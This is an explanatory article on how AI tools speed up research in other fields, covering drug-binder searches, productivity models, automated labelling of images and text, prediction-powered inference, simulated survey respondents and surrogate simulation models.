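# How AI tools speed up research in fields other than AI

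## Which parts of research can AI speed up?

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to predict, write or choose. Chemists, biologists, physicists and engineers use it to read papers, predict the shapes of molecules, replace slow simulations, pick the next experiment and run laboratory machines. AI makes some part of the work cheaper or faster, and how much the whole project gains depends on which part. A search for a new antiviral drug includes most of the usual parts of a research project.

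### One project from question to result

Many drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. Finding a few molecules that attach to the protein, called binders, is an early step towards a drug. In the CACHE (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments) competitions, teams search by computer for binders of the same protein, and laboratories then test their picks. *CACHE Challenge #3* (Herasymenko, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes the third competition, which targeted Mac1, part of a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. Mac1 helps the virus counter the body's antiviral defences.

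The researchers had the narrow goal of finding molecules that bind Mac1, have a new chemical skeleton, and lack a carboxylic acid, a chemical group that tends to cause problems in tests on cells. They started with laboratory data from other groups, who had already found more than 200 molecular fragments that bind Mac1.

The teams then ran simulations. All 23 used docking, which fits a molecule into a pocket of the protein and scores the fit, and 17 added machine learning. One team docked a small sample of a huge chemical library, then trained a neural network on the scores to predict them for billions of molecules. Such a network is a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slow simulation or a costly measurement. Each team then had to choose its experiments, because it could order no more than 100 compounds.

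Enamine, a chemical supplier, made 1,739 compounds. A first assay (a laboratory measurement) flagged 302 of them as possible binders or as unclear. A repeat at three concentrations cut these to 166, and a second assay, which detects binding in a different way, confirmed 28, or about one in 62 of the compounds made. The laboratories also soaked every compound into crystals of the protein Mac1 and found 44 bound to it. Half of these had not shown clear binding in the assays, perhaps because they bound too weakly. To rule out a fluke in a single batch, the laboratories then tested 296 compounds closely related to the 28.

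The remaining step was analysis, and the result was disappointing. Most of the 1,739 compounds looked unlike anything in the literature, yet 27 of the 28 confirmed binders had the same kind of ring structure as earlier binders. Herasymenko and colleagues offer two explanations: the catalogue may hold no good alternatives, or the computer methods may be unable to find them. AI gave no obvious advantage. Of the seven best workflows, two used deep learning, one used a simpler learned filter, and four used only physics-based methods. But the workflows differed in so many other ways that the competition's results do not show what AI added.

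### Specialised models, language models and agents

The neural network in the Mac1 search is a specialised model, meaning an AI model trained on scientific data for one kind of prediction. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Some specialised models are predictive and estimate how well a given molecule binds, while others are generative and propose molecules that should bind. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) explain in *AI in Science* that a chemist can also use a predictive model to rank a long list of molecules and test from the top, so the difference matters less than it seems.

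A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose model trained mainly on text. Researchers use LLMs for reading, writing, coding and analysis, which are mostly different jobs from those that specialised models do. An agent is an LLM that is given a goal and tools, such as code execution or laboratory software, and works through many steps by itself.

An agent can also operate a specialised model. In *Boltz built its drug-discovery API ‘for agents as much as for people’*, Buntz (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in plain English to screen eight compounds against a well-studied cancer protein, using software from the company Boltz. The agent installed the software, estimated the cost, ran the job and ranked the results in about three and a half minutes. But Boltz's recommended filters had removed several of the most drug-like compounds before the model scored anything. At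 $0.025 per scored molecule, the bill of about $0.10 implies that the model scored only about four of the eight. The agent saved Buntz the work of setting up the screen but did not make the scores more accurate, and a user who looked only at the final ranking could easily have missed that the filters had removed compounds.

### Measuring research productivity

Research productivity is research progress per unit of research input. To make that precise, economists write research as a production function, an equation that relates what goes in to what comes out. Agrawal and colleagues use a form that goes back to the economist Paul Romer:

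new ideas per year = productivity × existing ideas × scientists

The rate at which scientists produce new ideas is Ȧ = ω × A × S, where A is the stock of existing ideas, S is the number of scientists, and ω is their productivity. The equation includes A because scientists build on earlier work, and one scientist using an idea doesn't stop others from using it. Rearranging gives ω = (Ȧ/A)/S, so productivity is the growth rate of ideas divided by the number of scientists.

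By this measure research has become less productive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. One case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up the doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had dropped to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. A tool that doubled productivity would bring it back to roughly a ninth of that level.

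The measure is demanding, because productivity is constant only if a fixed number of scientists keeps ideas growing at a fixed percentage. Suppose that 10 scientists start with 100 ideas and add 10 a year. Later, 20 scientists have 1,000 ideas and add 40 a year. Each scientist now produces twice as many ideas, yet ω has fallen from 0.01 to 0.002, because twice as many scientists now add 4% a year instead of 10%. Agrawal and colleagues accept that ideas in such a case are in an important sense getting easier to find, but they keep the stricter measure so that their results fit the existing literature.

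Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the usual reading of the decline. They followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research and development (R&D) input rose. The link between a firm's patent growth and its growth in labour productivity held fairly steady, but the part of productivity growth that patents didn't account for shrank. This does not settle the matter, because a firm can file more patents on smaller advances, which makes patent counts a rough measure of ideas. But it does mean that Bloom's measure can fall without researchers getting worse at inventing things.

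### Four stages multiplied together

To show where a tool might raise productivity, ω, Agrawal and colleagues split it into four factors, one for each stage of a project, so that ω = α × β × γ × δ. They illustrate the stages with the search for a small-molecule drug, and the Mac1 competition fits these stages well.

| Stage | What the factor measures | In the search for a Mac1 binder |
|---|---|---|
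| Question generation (α) | The chance that a team arrives at a question in a given period | Noticing that good binders with a new skeleton and no carboxylic acid are missing |
| Idea generation (β) | How readily the team finds a workable idea among combinations of existing ones | Deciding which molecules to search and what counts as success |
| Design generation (γ) | The chance that a proposed design passes its test | Picking the compounds to order |
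| Testing (δ) | Tests per scientist per unit of time | Making the compounds and running the assays |

The stock of existing knowledge enters the model at the idea stage. With A ideas there are 2^A − 1 possible combinations, far too many to search, so Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number a team can consider grows only in proportion to A. If each combination has a small, constant chance of being good enough, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − e^(−βA), which is close to βA when βA is small. They say they chose strong assumptions to get this simple form.

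In the design stage, researchers search many candidates for a rare one that works. If one molecule among N works and the team picks at random, each test succeeds with probability 1/N. A model that has learned what successful molecules look like raises that probability to γ, and the team then needs 1/γ tests on average.

Output per scientist is the product α × βA × γ × δ. For a team with α of 0.5, βA of 0.1, γ of 0.02 and δ of 10 tests a month, the product is 0.01, or one success per scientist every 100 months. Doubling either γ to 0.04 or δ to 20 tests a month cuts the wait to 50 months. Doubling both cuts it to 25 months, and doubling all four factors makes output 16 times as high.

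This arithmetic assumes that no stage limits the others. Agrawal and colleagues assume their team has enough scientists to run every test that the earlier stages call for. In a laboratory whose machines are already busy all day, better questions would only lengthen the queue for them.

Some of the four factors are also easier to raise than others. Agrawal and colleagues argue that AI has so far shown the most promise in design. They use Demis Hassabis's three conditions for a problem that suits AI: too many candidates to try them all, a clear goal to train the model towards, and enough real or simulated data. Hassabis is the head of Google DeepMind. Picking molecules often meets all three conditions, but choosing a question or forming an explanation often lacks enough data, so they expect human judgment to remain indispensable for those tasks for now. This is a working assumption, and evidence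 in their own chapter suggests it may not last. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must guess a rule from a few examples, the best AI systems' scores rose from low single digits in 2025 to 54.2% by January 2026, compared with 60% for an individual human.

The stages look different outside drug discovery. In mathematics, the question is an unproven conjecture, the design is the structure of a proof, and testing means checking that the proof is correct, which needs no chemicals or patients. In a science that aims to explain something, the design is an experiment that could show that the explanation is wrong. Real projects also return to earlier stages, for example when a failed design makes the team revise its question.

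### Three ways a tool can help

In the simplest case, AI shortens a task that researchers already do. Enterololin, a candidate antibiotic for people with inflammatory bowel disease, came out of a laboratory screen of about 11,000 molecules and a series of filters, according to the review *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*. Jon Stokes's laboratory at McMaster University in Canada then used AI to help study how the drug kills bacteria. A specialised model called DiffDock took 100 seconds to predict which group of proteins it attacks. In McMaster University's *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD*, Stokes says a thorough study of a drug's mechanism can take up to two years and cost around $2 million; this one took six months and cost $60,000.

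The prediction took almost none of those six months. MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* describes how the group tested it. They bred resistant bacteria and found their mutations in the genes for the predicted target, measured which genes the drug switched on or off, and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn the target down. All the results agreed with DiffDock's prediction. Knowing where to look presumably saved the group time. It is hard to say how much, because the comparison is between one project and a laboratory head's estimate of how long such projects can take.

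A tool can also cut the number of attempts needed, which means raising γ in the four-stage model. *Rise of AI Technologies in Virtual Screening* (Cecchini and Sinenka, 2026) tested Boltz-2, a model that predicts how strongly molecules bind, on lists of candidates for ten proteins. Earlier computer screens had produced the lists, and laboratory assays had shown which candidates bound. Boltz-2 picked out binders with twice the success rate of any other method of re-ranking the lists. If a gain of that size carried over to the Mac1 competition, chemists would have to make about 31 compounds for each confirmed binder instead of 62. That is uncertain, because success is easier to show on lists with known answers than on a new protein.

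Finally, AI may make possible some research that was impossible before. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, give the example of optical lenses, which were useful as spectacles but also led to microscopes and telescopes. These let people see very small and very distant things for the first time and opened new fields of study. An early AI case, which Agrawal and colleagues retell, is a 2024 study by the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan. They had an algorithm alter photographs of defendants step by step towards faces that judges were more likely to release before trial, and then asked people to name what had changed. One answer was that the faces had become fuller, a pattern that someone looking through the original photographs would be unlikely to notice. This sort of gain is hard to describe as a multiple, because if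 the chance of finding such a pattern was practically zero before, doubling it would not have helped.

### Inventing a method of invention

Economists call a tool of this last sort the invention of a method of inventing. Zvi Griliches used the phrase in the 1950s for double-cross hybridisation, the technique behind hybrid corn. Breeders had previously concentrated on better ways of self-fertilising corn, and hybridisation gave them a general procedure for producing new varieties suited to different localities. Building on this idea, Cockburn and colleagues distinguish research tools that only make an existing kind of research cheaper or better from those that change the "playbook", meaning the problems researchers consider feasible and how they approach them. A new playbook can still be limited to one area. Genetically engineered mice, for example, transformed biomedical research but not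 aerospace. Cockburn and colleagues thought deep learning unusual because it might change the method of research in a great many fields at once.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI, the family that includes LLMs, with three older inventions. The light bulb made workers more productive, but productivity stopped growing once every workplace had one. The electric dynamo kept growth going for longer because it led to further inventions and kept improving. The microscope made research more efficient, which raised the rate of invention. The paper concludes that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. Generative AI can help with observation, for instance by filling in damaged parts of an image, and with analysis, communication and the organisation of research.

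The 2025 working paper cites "substantial evidence" for this conclusion, while the published version, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), cites "suggestive evidence". The softer wording fits better because the evidence is mostly about how much AI is used. In the data they use, people in scientific occupations account for 6.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude models, compared with 0.9% of employment, but scientific discovery tasks make up only 0.9% of all requests. Patents on AI have also risen, but these count inventions in AI more than inventions made with it. Baily and colleagues also leave open whether an LLM's draft saves time once a researcher has checked and edited it, and whether generative models can understand the underlying structure of a phenomenon well enough to state its laws.

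## How does AI make data cheaper to gather and measure?

The teams in the Mac1 search started from measurements other groups had already made. Many researchers must first collect pictures, documents, instrument readings or interviews and turn them into numbers they can analyse. This work belongs to testing in the four-stage model, so a tool that speeds it up raises δ. The savings can be very large, but they are easy to overrate because a cheap, mostly correct dataset can still give the wrong answer to the researchers' question.

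### Labelling pictures

A camera trap is a camera with a motion sensor that ecologists leave outdoors to photograph passing animals. One project can produce millions of pictures, and someone has to note which species appears in each. AI can do this in two steps. First, a detector removes the pictures with no animals. Then a classifier, trained on pictures that people labelled, gives each remaining picture a species and a confidence score.

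Rangers in the Warddeken Indigenous Protected Area in northern Australia used a detector called MegaDetector as a first step, to filter out empty pictures. According to Xinhua's *AI cuts wildlife monitoring workload for Indigenous rangers in Australia* (2026), it cut the number of pictures that needed analysis from 925,088 to 172,290, and the processing time from six months to two. The number of pictures fell by 81% but the time by only 67%, probably because a person can dismiss an empty picture at a glance, so the detector removed the easiest part of the job.

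Researchers at Washington State University and Google tried to do without human reviewers. Ferguson reports in *AI cuts wildlife tracking time from months to days* that a team of students normally needs six or seven months, and sometimes a year, to label the pictures from such a project. The job took about a week with Google's classifier SpeciesNet. The researchers then fitted the same statistical models to the AI's labels and to experts' labels, and compared where each species seemed to live and which features of the environment mattered to it. The results agreed in roughly 85–90% of cases.

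They agreed so well partly because ecologists use the labels in occupancy models, which estimate the share of sites a species uses from repeated checks of each site. If a deer walks past a camera twelve times in a week and the classifier recognises it nine times, the deer still counts as present that week. But a lynx may pass only once, and if the classifier misses it, the lynx goes unrecorded that week. Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025), in *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, found that classification errors, especially for rare or nocturnal species, can substantially bias occupancy models.

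A small amount of human review can correct much of the error from AI labels if people look at the right pictures. Tabak (2026), in *Which camera-trap images to review?*, used four surveys from the United States, South Africa and Malawi in which people had already labelled every picture. Where SpeciesNet could recognize the local animals, occupancy estimates based on its labels alone differed from those based on the full human review by an average of 0.06 to 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. But it missed the Canada lynx and the nyala, an African antelope, and in Malawi the average error was 0.24.

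Tabak then simulated several ways of sharing the work between people and the classifier. In the best one, a reviewer first checks two bursts of pictures from each camera. Then, for each species, site and week still without a confirmed sighting, the reviewer checks only the classifier's most confident suggestion. The classifier retrains after each round, and the review stops when new confirmations become scarce. This method required reviewing 15–27% of the pictures and reduced the average error to 0.04 or less, including for lynx. Reviewing the pictures that the classifier was least sure about did little better than picking at random. An occupancy model needs one good sighting per week, so checking a blurred tenth picture of the same deer doesn't improve it.

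Computing time is hardly a limit any more. Parks Victoria's *Victoria leading the way with AI tools to better protect wildlife* (2026) describes a model for 212 species that processes more than a thousand pictures a minute with above 95% accuracy. At that rate, processing all 925,088 Warddeken pictures would take about 15 hours. Rangers also use AI to search aerial pictures of Australian beaches where turtles nest for signs of feral pigs. NESP Resilient Landscapes Hub's *Using artificial intelligence to protect baby turtles from feral pigs* reports that this covers twice the length of coastline in two hours instead of a month.

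### Turning text into data

Papers, archives and survey answers hold a lot of information that nobody has put into a table. To extract it, a researcher writes a codebook, a set of rules that defines each variable and its categories. An LLM then applies the rules to one document at a time and returns a category or a value. It might return the temperature and yield of a reaction from a chemistry paper, or whether a sentence in a party manifesto leans left or right. A script collects the answers in a table. Older text classifiers had to be trained on many hand-labelled examples, whereas an LLM can work from the rules alone.

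Most of the human work then goes into checking. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) collected 2,400 human judgments about 100 interview excerpts and compared them with an LLM's ratings of the same excerpts. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-5.4 reached 0.74 against the median human rating. Two rewordings of the prompt gave 0.71 and 0.67, so the wording mattered a little. Once a check like this has succeeded, rating another 10,000 excerpts takes almost no human time.

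Skipping the check is risky because bad output can look just like good output. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested LLM agents on preparing data from surveys that follow people over many years. Data prepared by the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave exactly the same results as correctly prepared data in all six regressions. The worst model, Ministral 3 14B, wrote scripts that ran without a warning and produced tidy variables, but a recoding mistake changed the estimated link between economic activity and income at age 32 from −£38.64 to +£10.60. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed the mistake.

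### Getting more from each hour of an instrument

Low-noise measurements are slow because noise shrinks only with the square root of the measuring time. To halve the noise in an image, a microscopist has to collect light for four times as long. A denoising model trained on pairs of short- and long-exposure images of the same object can predict the long-exposure image from a new short one. If it halves the noise, one hour of imaging with the model gives the same noise level as four hours without it. But the model may fill in what its training images usually contained and smooth away a structure that was not in them.

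AI can also choose what an instrument measures in detail. A microscope might scan a whole slide quickly at low magnification while a classifier picks the areas to image slowly in detail. If one area in 20 is of interest and the classifier picks exactly those, the time spent on detailed images falls by 95%. But any area the classifier wrongly skips won't get a detailed image, and nobody will notice the mistake unless the microscope also images some skipped areas at random.

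Some instruments collect so much data that they would be of little use without automatic sorting. The Imaging FlowCytobot, an underwater device that photographs particles in seawater, produced 421,238 labelled images at Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in the US in 2013 alone. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used a neural network trained on images up to 2012 to separate plankton from debris in images from 2014. When they relied on the network's labels without correcting them, the estimated range for the amount of plankton did not include the true figure. The mix of plankton and debris had changed between the years, which altered how often the network mistook debris for plankton relative to the reverse.

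### Interviewing people

Interviews give researchers richer answers than questionnaires, but each one takes up an interviewer's time. An AI interviewer is an LLM that works through an interview guide and, depending on each answer, either follows up or moves on to the next topic. In the two studies that *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) describes, participants could open a link and talk to the AI without an appointment. One hundred half-hour interviews would take a human interviewer 50 hours, not counting scheduling, while an AI system could conduct them all in the same half hour.

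Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, compared the quality of AI and human interviews by randomly assigning 41 university students to a text-chat interview with either an AI system or a trained but non-expert human. The interviews lasted about equally long, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out roughly 65% more text per interview.

*AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software used in the experiment, attributes the extra text to how much faster the AI formulates its questions. The gap may well be smaller in spoken interviews, where a human interviewer doesn't have to type. Only students who talked to the AI skipped questions, which suggests that they took it less seriously. Answers to single questions were longer with human interviewers, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.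 With 41 students and no expert interviewers, the experiment supports using AI for large numbers of simple interviews but not for delicate ones. The software engineering researchers, drawing on their own experience, similarly recommend AI interviewers for short, low-risk interviews.

### How accurate labels can give wrong answers

A researcher who checks a model's accuracy will usually be reassured by a figure such as 94%. But most research compares groups, and for a comparison it matters where the other 6% falls. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, put the condition precisely. Let Y be the true label, Ŷ the model's label and e = Ŷ − Y the error. If researchers use Ŷ as the outcome in a regression on some variables X, the estimates are unbiased only if

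E[e | X] = 0,

meaning that the errors average out to zero for every combination of the variables studied.

Yang and Wang illustrate this with a simulated drug trial. An annotator reads the notes on 10,000 patients and records whether each had a side effect. The true effect of the drug on the risk of side effects, measured as a coefficient in a logistic regression, is 1.0. They compared three imaginary annotators:

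| Annotator's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator produced the estimate closest to the truth. Its mistakes were random, so they made the groups look more alike and pulled the estimate towards zero. The other two made far fewer mistakes, but each made them mostly in one group. As a result, the first made the drug look much safer than it was, and the second made it look more dangerous.

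The same problem can affect real studies. Yang and Wang reanalysed a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils in 30 US schools, where trained people had scored the pupils' essays. The human scores gave an effect of 0.44. When eight LLMs scored the same essays by the same rubric, the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The programme appeared to work with all eight models, but a school deciding whether it was worth the money would get very different advice depending on the model. Choosing the model that agreed best with the human scores would not have helped much, because that model, with a correlation of 0.73, gave a rather modest effect, while the model whose effect was closest to 0.44 had a correlation of only 0.65. In a second study, on how Russian state television assigns credit and blame for economic news, using some of the models reversed the finding.

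### LLM hacking

Researchers can choose among many models and prompt wordings, and each choice produces slightly different data. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. The name comes from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. LLM hacking happens earlier, while researchers are producing the data, and it can happen by accident.

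Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as identifying a text's political leaning or judging whether a tweet is humorous. Eighteen LLMs labelled texts that people had already labelled, using five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels. The researchers also wrote 2,361 hypotheses that someone might test with such data, for example that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested every hypothesis once with the human labels and again with each set of LLM labels. They counted an LLM-based conclusion as wrong if the LLM labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels showed one, or showed one in the opposite direction.

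Labels from even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models did so about 50% of the time. Random labels would have done so 53% of the time. With GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, researchers would have reported a difference in 26% of the cases where there was none. Where there was a difference, they would have missed it in 32% of cases and reported it in the wrong direction in 4%.

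A researcher who wanted to create or hide a significant difference could nearly always do so by choosing the right model and prompt. At least one combination produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. These figures show what deliberate manipulation could achieve, because each hypothesis was tested with at least 90 combinations. Even with only the seven strongest models, a researcher could still create a false difference for 69.7% of the hypotheses and hide a difference for 68.1%.

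High accuracy gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% (a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and false labels) still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The risk was highest for borderline results, where a few changed labels can turn a significant result into a non-significant one. Some of the 31% is therefore less alarming than it sounds, since two teams of human coders would also disagree about borderline cases. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) argue in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* that critics of LLMs often compare several models with a single group of human coders, when a fair test would use several groups of coders too.

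The models in Baumann's experiment are also old. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the error rate of Llama models only from 36.6% to 31.6%. No comparable test exists for the newest models, whose error rate may well be lower. But Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, working with three datasets, found that the choice of how to measure a variable could still flip the sign of a result.

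### Prediction-powered inference

The repair is to have people label a small random sample and use it to measure the model's mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues worked out a general version, prediction-powered inference, which makes no assumptions about how the model works. To estimate an average, it takes the model's average label over the large sample and subtracts the model's average error on the small one:

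estimate = mean machine label (large sample) − mean of (machine label − hand label) (small sample)

Suppose an ecologist wants to know what share of camera-trap pictures contain an animal. A model labels 43% of 50,000 pictures as containing one. The ecologist labels another 500, drawn at random, and finds animals in 240, or 48%. The model flags 220 of those 500, or 44%, because it misses 23 pictures with animals and flags three without. Its mean error is 44% − 48% = −4 percentage points. Subtracting this from 43% gives a corrected estimate of 47%.

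The gain in precision comes from what the hand labels now have to measure. Without a model, they must pin down the share of pictures with animals, and the labels vary a lot: half are 1 and half are 0, which gives a variance of about 0.25. With the model, they only have to pin down its average error. The error is 0 for most pictures, so its variance is only about 0.05. The variance of the estimate is

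error variance / hand labels + variance of machine labels / machine labels.

The machine labels also have a variance of about 0.25, so the variance of the estimate is 0.05/500 + 0.25/50,000 = 0.0001 + 0.000005 = 0.000105. With the 500 hand labels alone, it would be 0.25/500 = 0.0005. The 95% margin of error therefore shrinks from ±4.4 percentage points to ±2.0. To match that without a model, the ecologist would need 0.25/0.000105, or about 2,400 hand labels.

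If the ecologist had relied on the model's labels alone, the estimate would have been 43% with a margin of ±0.4 points, which looks far more precise but is probably wrong by about ten times that margin. Even with unlimited machine labels, the variance of the corrected estimate could not fall below 0.05/500, the same variance as 2,500 hand labels would give.

The method gains nothing if the model's errors vary as much as the labels. For a yes-or-no label, if false positives and false negatives are equally common, the error variance equals the share of wrong labels. When half of the pictures contain an animal, the variance of the true labels is 0.25, so the gain disappears once the model gets 25% wrong. Rare species are hard for machine labelling here too. If a species appears in 2% of pictures, the variance of the true labels is only about 0.02, so even a model that is 98% accurate gives no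 gain.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real data, by counting how many trusted labels they needed to establish a finding with and without a model's help:

| Question | Trusted labels alone | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Do more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms? | 449 | 189 |
| Has the Amazon lost forest? (satellite images) | 35 | 21 |
| Are chemically modified parts of proteins more often disordered? (predicted structures) | 799 | 316 |
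| Is a yeast gene's median activity above a set level? | 900 | 764 |

The saving ranges from 15% to 60%. In the Amazon, getting a trusted label often requires a visit to the forest, so needing even 14 fewer labels is useful. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) separately confirmed that the method keeps false positives at the stated rate, whereas treating predictions as real data does not.

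The results for LLM labels in social science are less encouraging. Baumann and colleagues tested two similar methods. These sharply reduced false positives, in one case to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But they missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than mixing human and LLM labels without a correction. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no LLM labels worked best, with a wrong conclusion about 20% of the time. Based on the formula, this is probably because the LLMs made so many mistakes on many of these tasks that their labels added little information. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also found that correction reduces precision, but they recovered much of it by combining the labels of several models.

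The number of hand labels a researcher needs depends on the model's errors and on how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5–10% of the texts. The ecologist's 500 pictures are only 1% of the total, but they are enough because the model is good and the question is simple.

### When the hand-labelled sample is not representative

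All of this depends on the hand-labelled sample having the same mix of cases as the large one. Suppose the ecologist labels only daytime pictures because they are easier to judge. The model's estimate is 2 points too low for daytime pictures and 10 points too low for night pictures, and half of all the pictures are taken at night. The model's estimate is therefore 6 points too low on average, but the daytime sample corrects for only 2 of them. The corrected estimate is still 4 points too low, and its margin of error doesn't account for this.

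Drawing the sample at random avoids the problem. When that is impossible, fixes from Angelopoulos and colleagues can help in two special cases. In the first, the two samples contain different proportions of, for example, men and women, but the link between a person's characteristics and the outcome is the same in both. If the proportions are known, the researcher can give more weight to under-represented people. In the second, the outcome has become more or less common but each category still looks the same, as happened with the plankton. The researchers used the 2013 images to work out how often the network mistook plankton for debris and the reverse, applied these rates to the network's 2014 labels, and got a range that contained the true figure. If the samples differ in some unknown way, no formula can correct for it, so someone has to label new cases.

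### Simulated survey respondents

The most disputed way to make data cheaper is silicon sampling, which replaces human survey respondents with an LLM. A researcher gives the LLM a short description of a person, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio, and has it answer survey questions as that person would. Thousands of these answers cost very little compared with a real survey.

The best evidence that LLMs can stand in for survey respondents comes from market research. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a 2025 study by the consultancy PyMC Labs and the manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive. The study covered 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The LLM gave free-text answers, and the researchers converted each one to a rating by comparing it with reference statements. The simulated customers ranked the products by appeal almost as well as a repeat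 survey of real people, reaching about 90% of human test–retest reliability. A company could use this method to drop weak ideas before paying for a real survey.

Political attitudes are harder to predict. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave LLMs some of each Taiwanese respondent's answers and had them predict that person's answers to other questions. The LLMs were right 52% of the time, within six percentage points of a conventional model trained on other people in the same survey. This suggests that much of the difficulty is that people's answers are hard to predict by any method, rather than a weakness of LLMs. But accuracy was 67% for attitudes to political parties and only 23% for sovereignty, one of the central issues in Taiwanese politics.

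Sceptics have found three main weaknesses in these simulations. First, they rely heavily on stereotypes. In a European survey cited in *Answering the persona*, the correlation between simulated and real country averages was 0.52 when the prompt named the country and −0.03 when it didn't. Second, their accuracy varies between groups. A Singapore study cited in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found them more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Third, *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) points out that a simulation can get each answer roughly right but the links between answers wrong. This third weakness matters most for research, because social scientists usually want to know how one attitude relates to another, or how it differs between groups.

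So far the evidence supports using simulated respondents to try out questions and to rank simple options, but not to find out what a population thinks. If simulated answers match human answers on one survey, that is only weak evidence that they will match on the next. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) therefore has researchers collect some human answers to the same question before deciding whether to trust, correct or abandon the simulation. This still saves money if a few hundred people can replace several thousand, but without any real respondents, researchers cannot tell from the survey itself whether its results are right.

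## How does AI make simulation faster?

Simulated survey respondents are hard to trust partly because nobody has equations for how people answer questions. Scientists do have equations for the weather and for the atoms in a molecule, and have tested them for decades, but a computer may need hours to solve them for a single case. A surrogate model can take over most of that work. In the four-stage model, using a surrogate raises δ wherever the test is a simulation.

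### Building a surrogate

Suppose an engineer is looking for a good turbine blade, and simulating the airflow around one shape takes an hour. The engineer first simulates 1,000 shapes and records how efficient each one is. The engineer then uses these results to train a neural network to predict efficiency from shape, until its predictions come close to the simulated results, and checks it on some shapes kept out of the training. The trained network can predict the efficiency of a new shape in seconds. One of the Mac1 teams built its surrogate for docking in the same way.

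The network is faster because it skips intermediate steps. A weather simulation has to advance a few minutes at a time to stay stable, but a network can jump six hours at once. A quantum-mechanical calculation has to work out the arrangement of the electrons before it can give a molecule's energy, while a network predicts the energy directly from the positions of the atoms. It can do this only because it has been trained on a large number of finished calculations.

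### When a surrogate pays for itself

To see whether the expense is worth it, measure every cost in runs of the slow simulation. Let N be the number of training runs, T the cost of training the network, s the cost of one query to the network and Q the number of queries. The surrogate costs N + T + sQ in total, and the slow simulation would cost Q. The surrogate is cheaper when

Q > (N + T) / (1 − s),

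and since s is usually tiny, this is very nearly Q > N + T. If training the engineer's network costs as much as 200 simulations, it pays for itself after about 1,200 queries. If each query is 1,000 times faster than a simulation, 10,000 queries cost 1,210 runs instead of 10,000, which is a gain of only 8. Even after a million queries the gain is about 450, because the training runs still count.

The second limit is how much the engineer trusts the network. The engineer will probably run the slow simulation on the most promising shapes and any that look strange. If a share p of the queries still needs the slow simulation, the average query takes s + p times as long as a slow simulation, so the speedup is 1/(s + p), which cannot exceed 1/p.

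| Share still simulated (p) | Gain if the surrogate is 1,000 times faster | Gain if it is 100,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 91 | 99.9 |
| 5% | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When p is 5%, making the network a hundred times faster raises the gain from 19.6 to 20, while making it reliable enough to lower p to 1% raises the gain to 91. Past a certain speed, improving accuracy or identifying which answers are unreliable helps more than making the network faster still.

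### Weather forecasting

A conventional weather forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a recent short forecast. A supercomputer then solves the equations of motion from that estimate. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has also produced such estimates for past decades, and the resulting dataset, ERA5, is the main training data for AI weather models.

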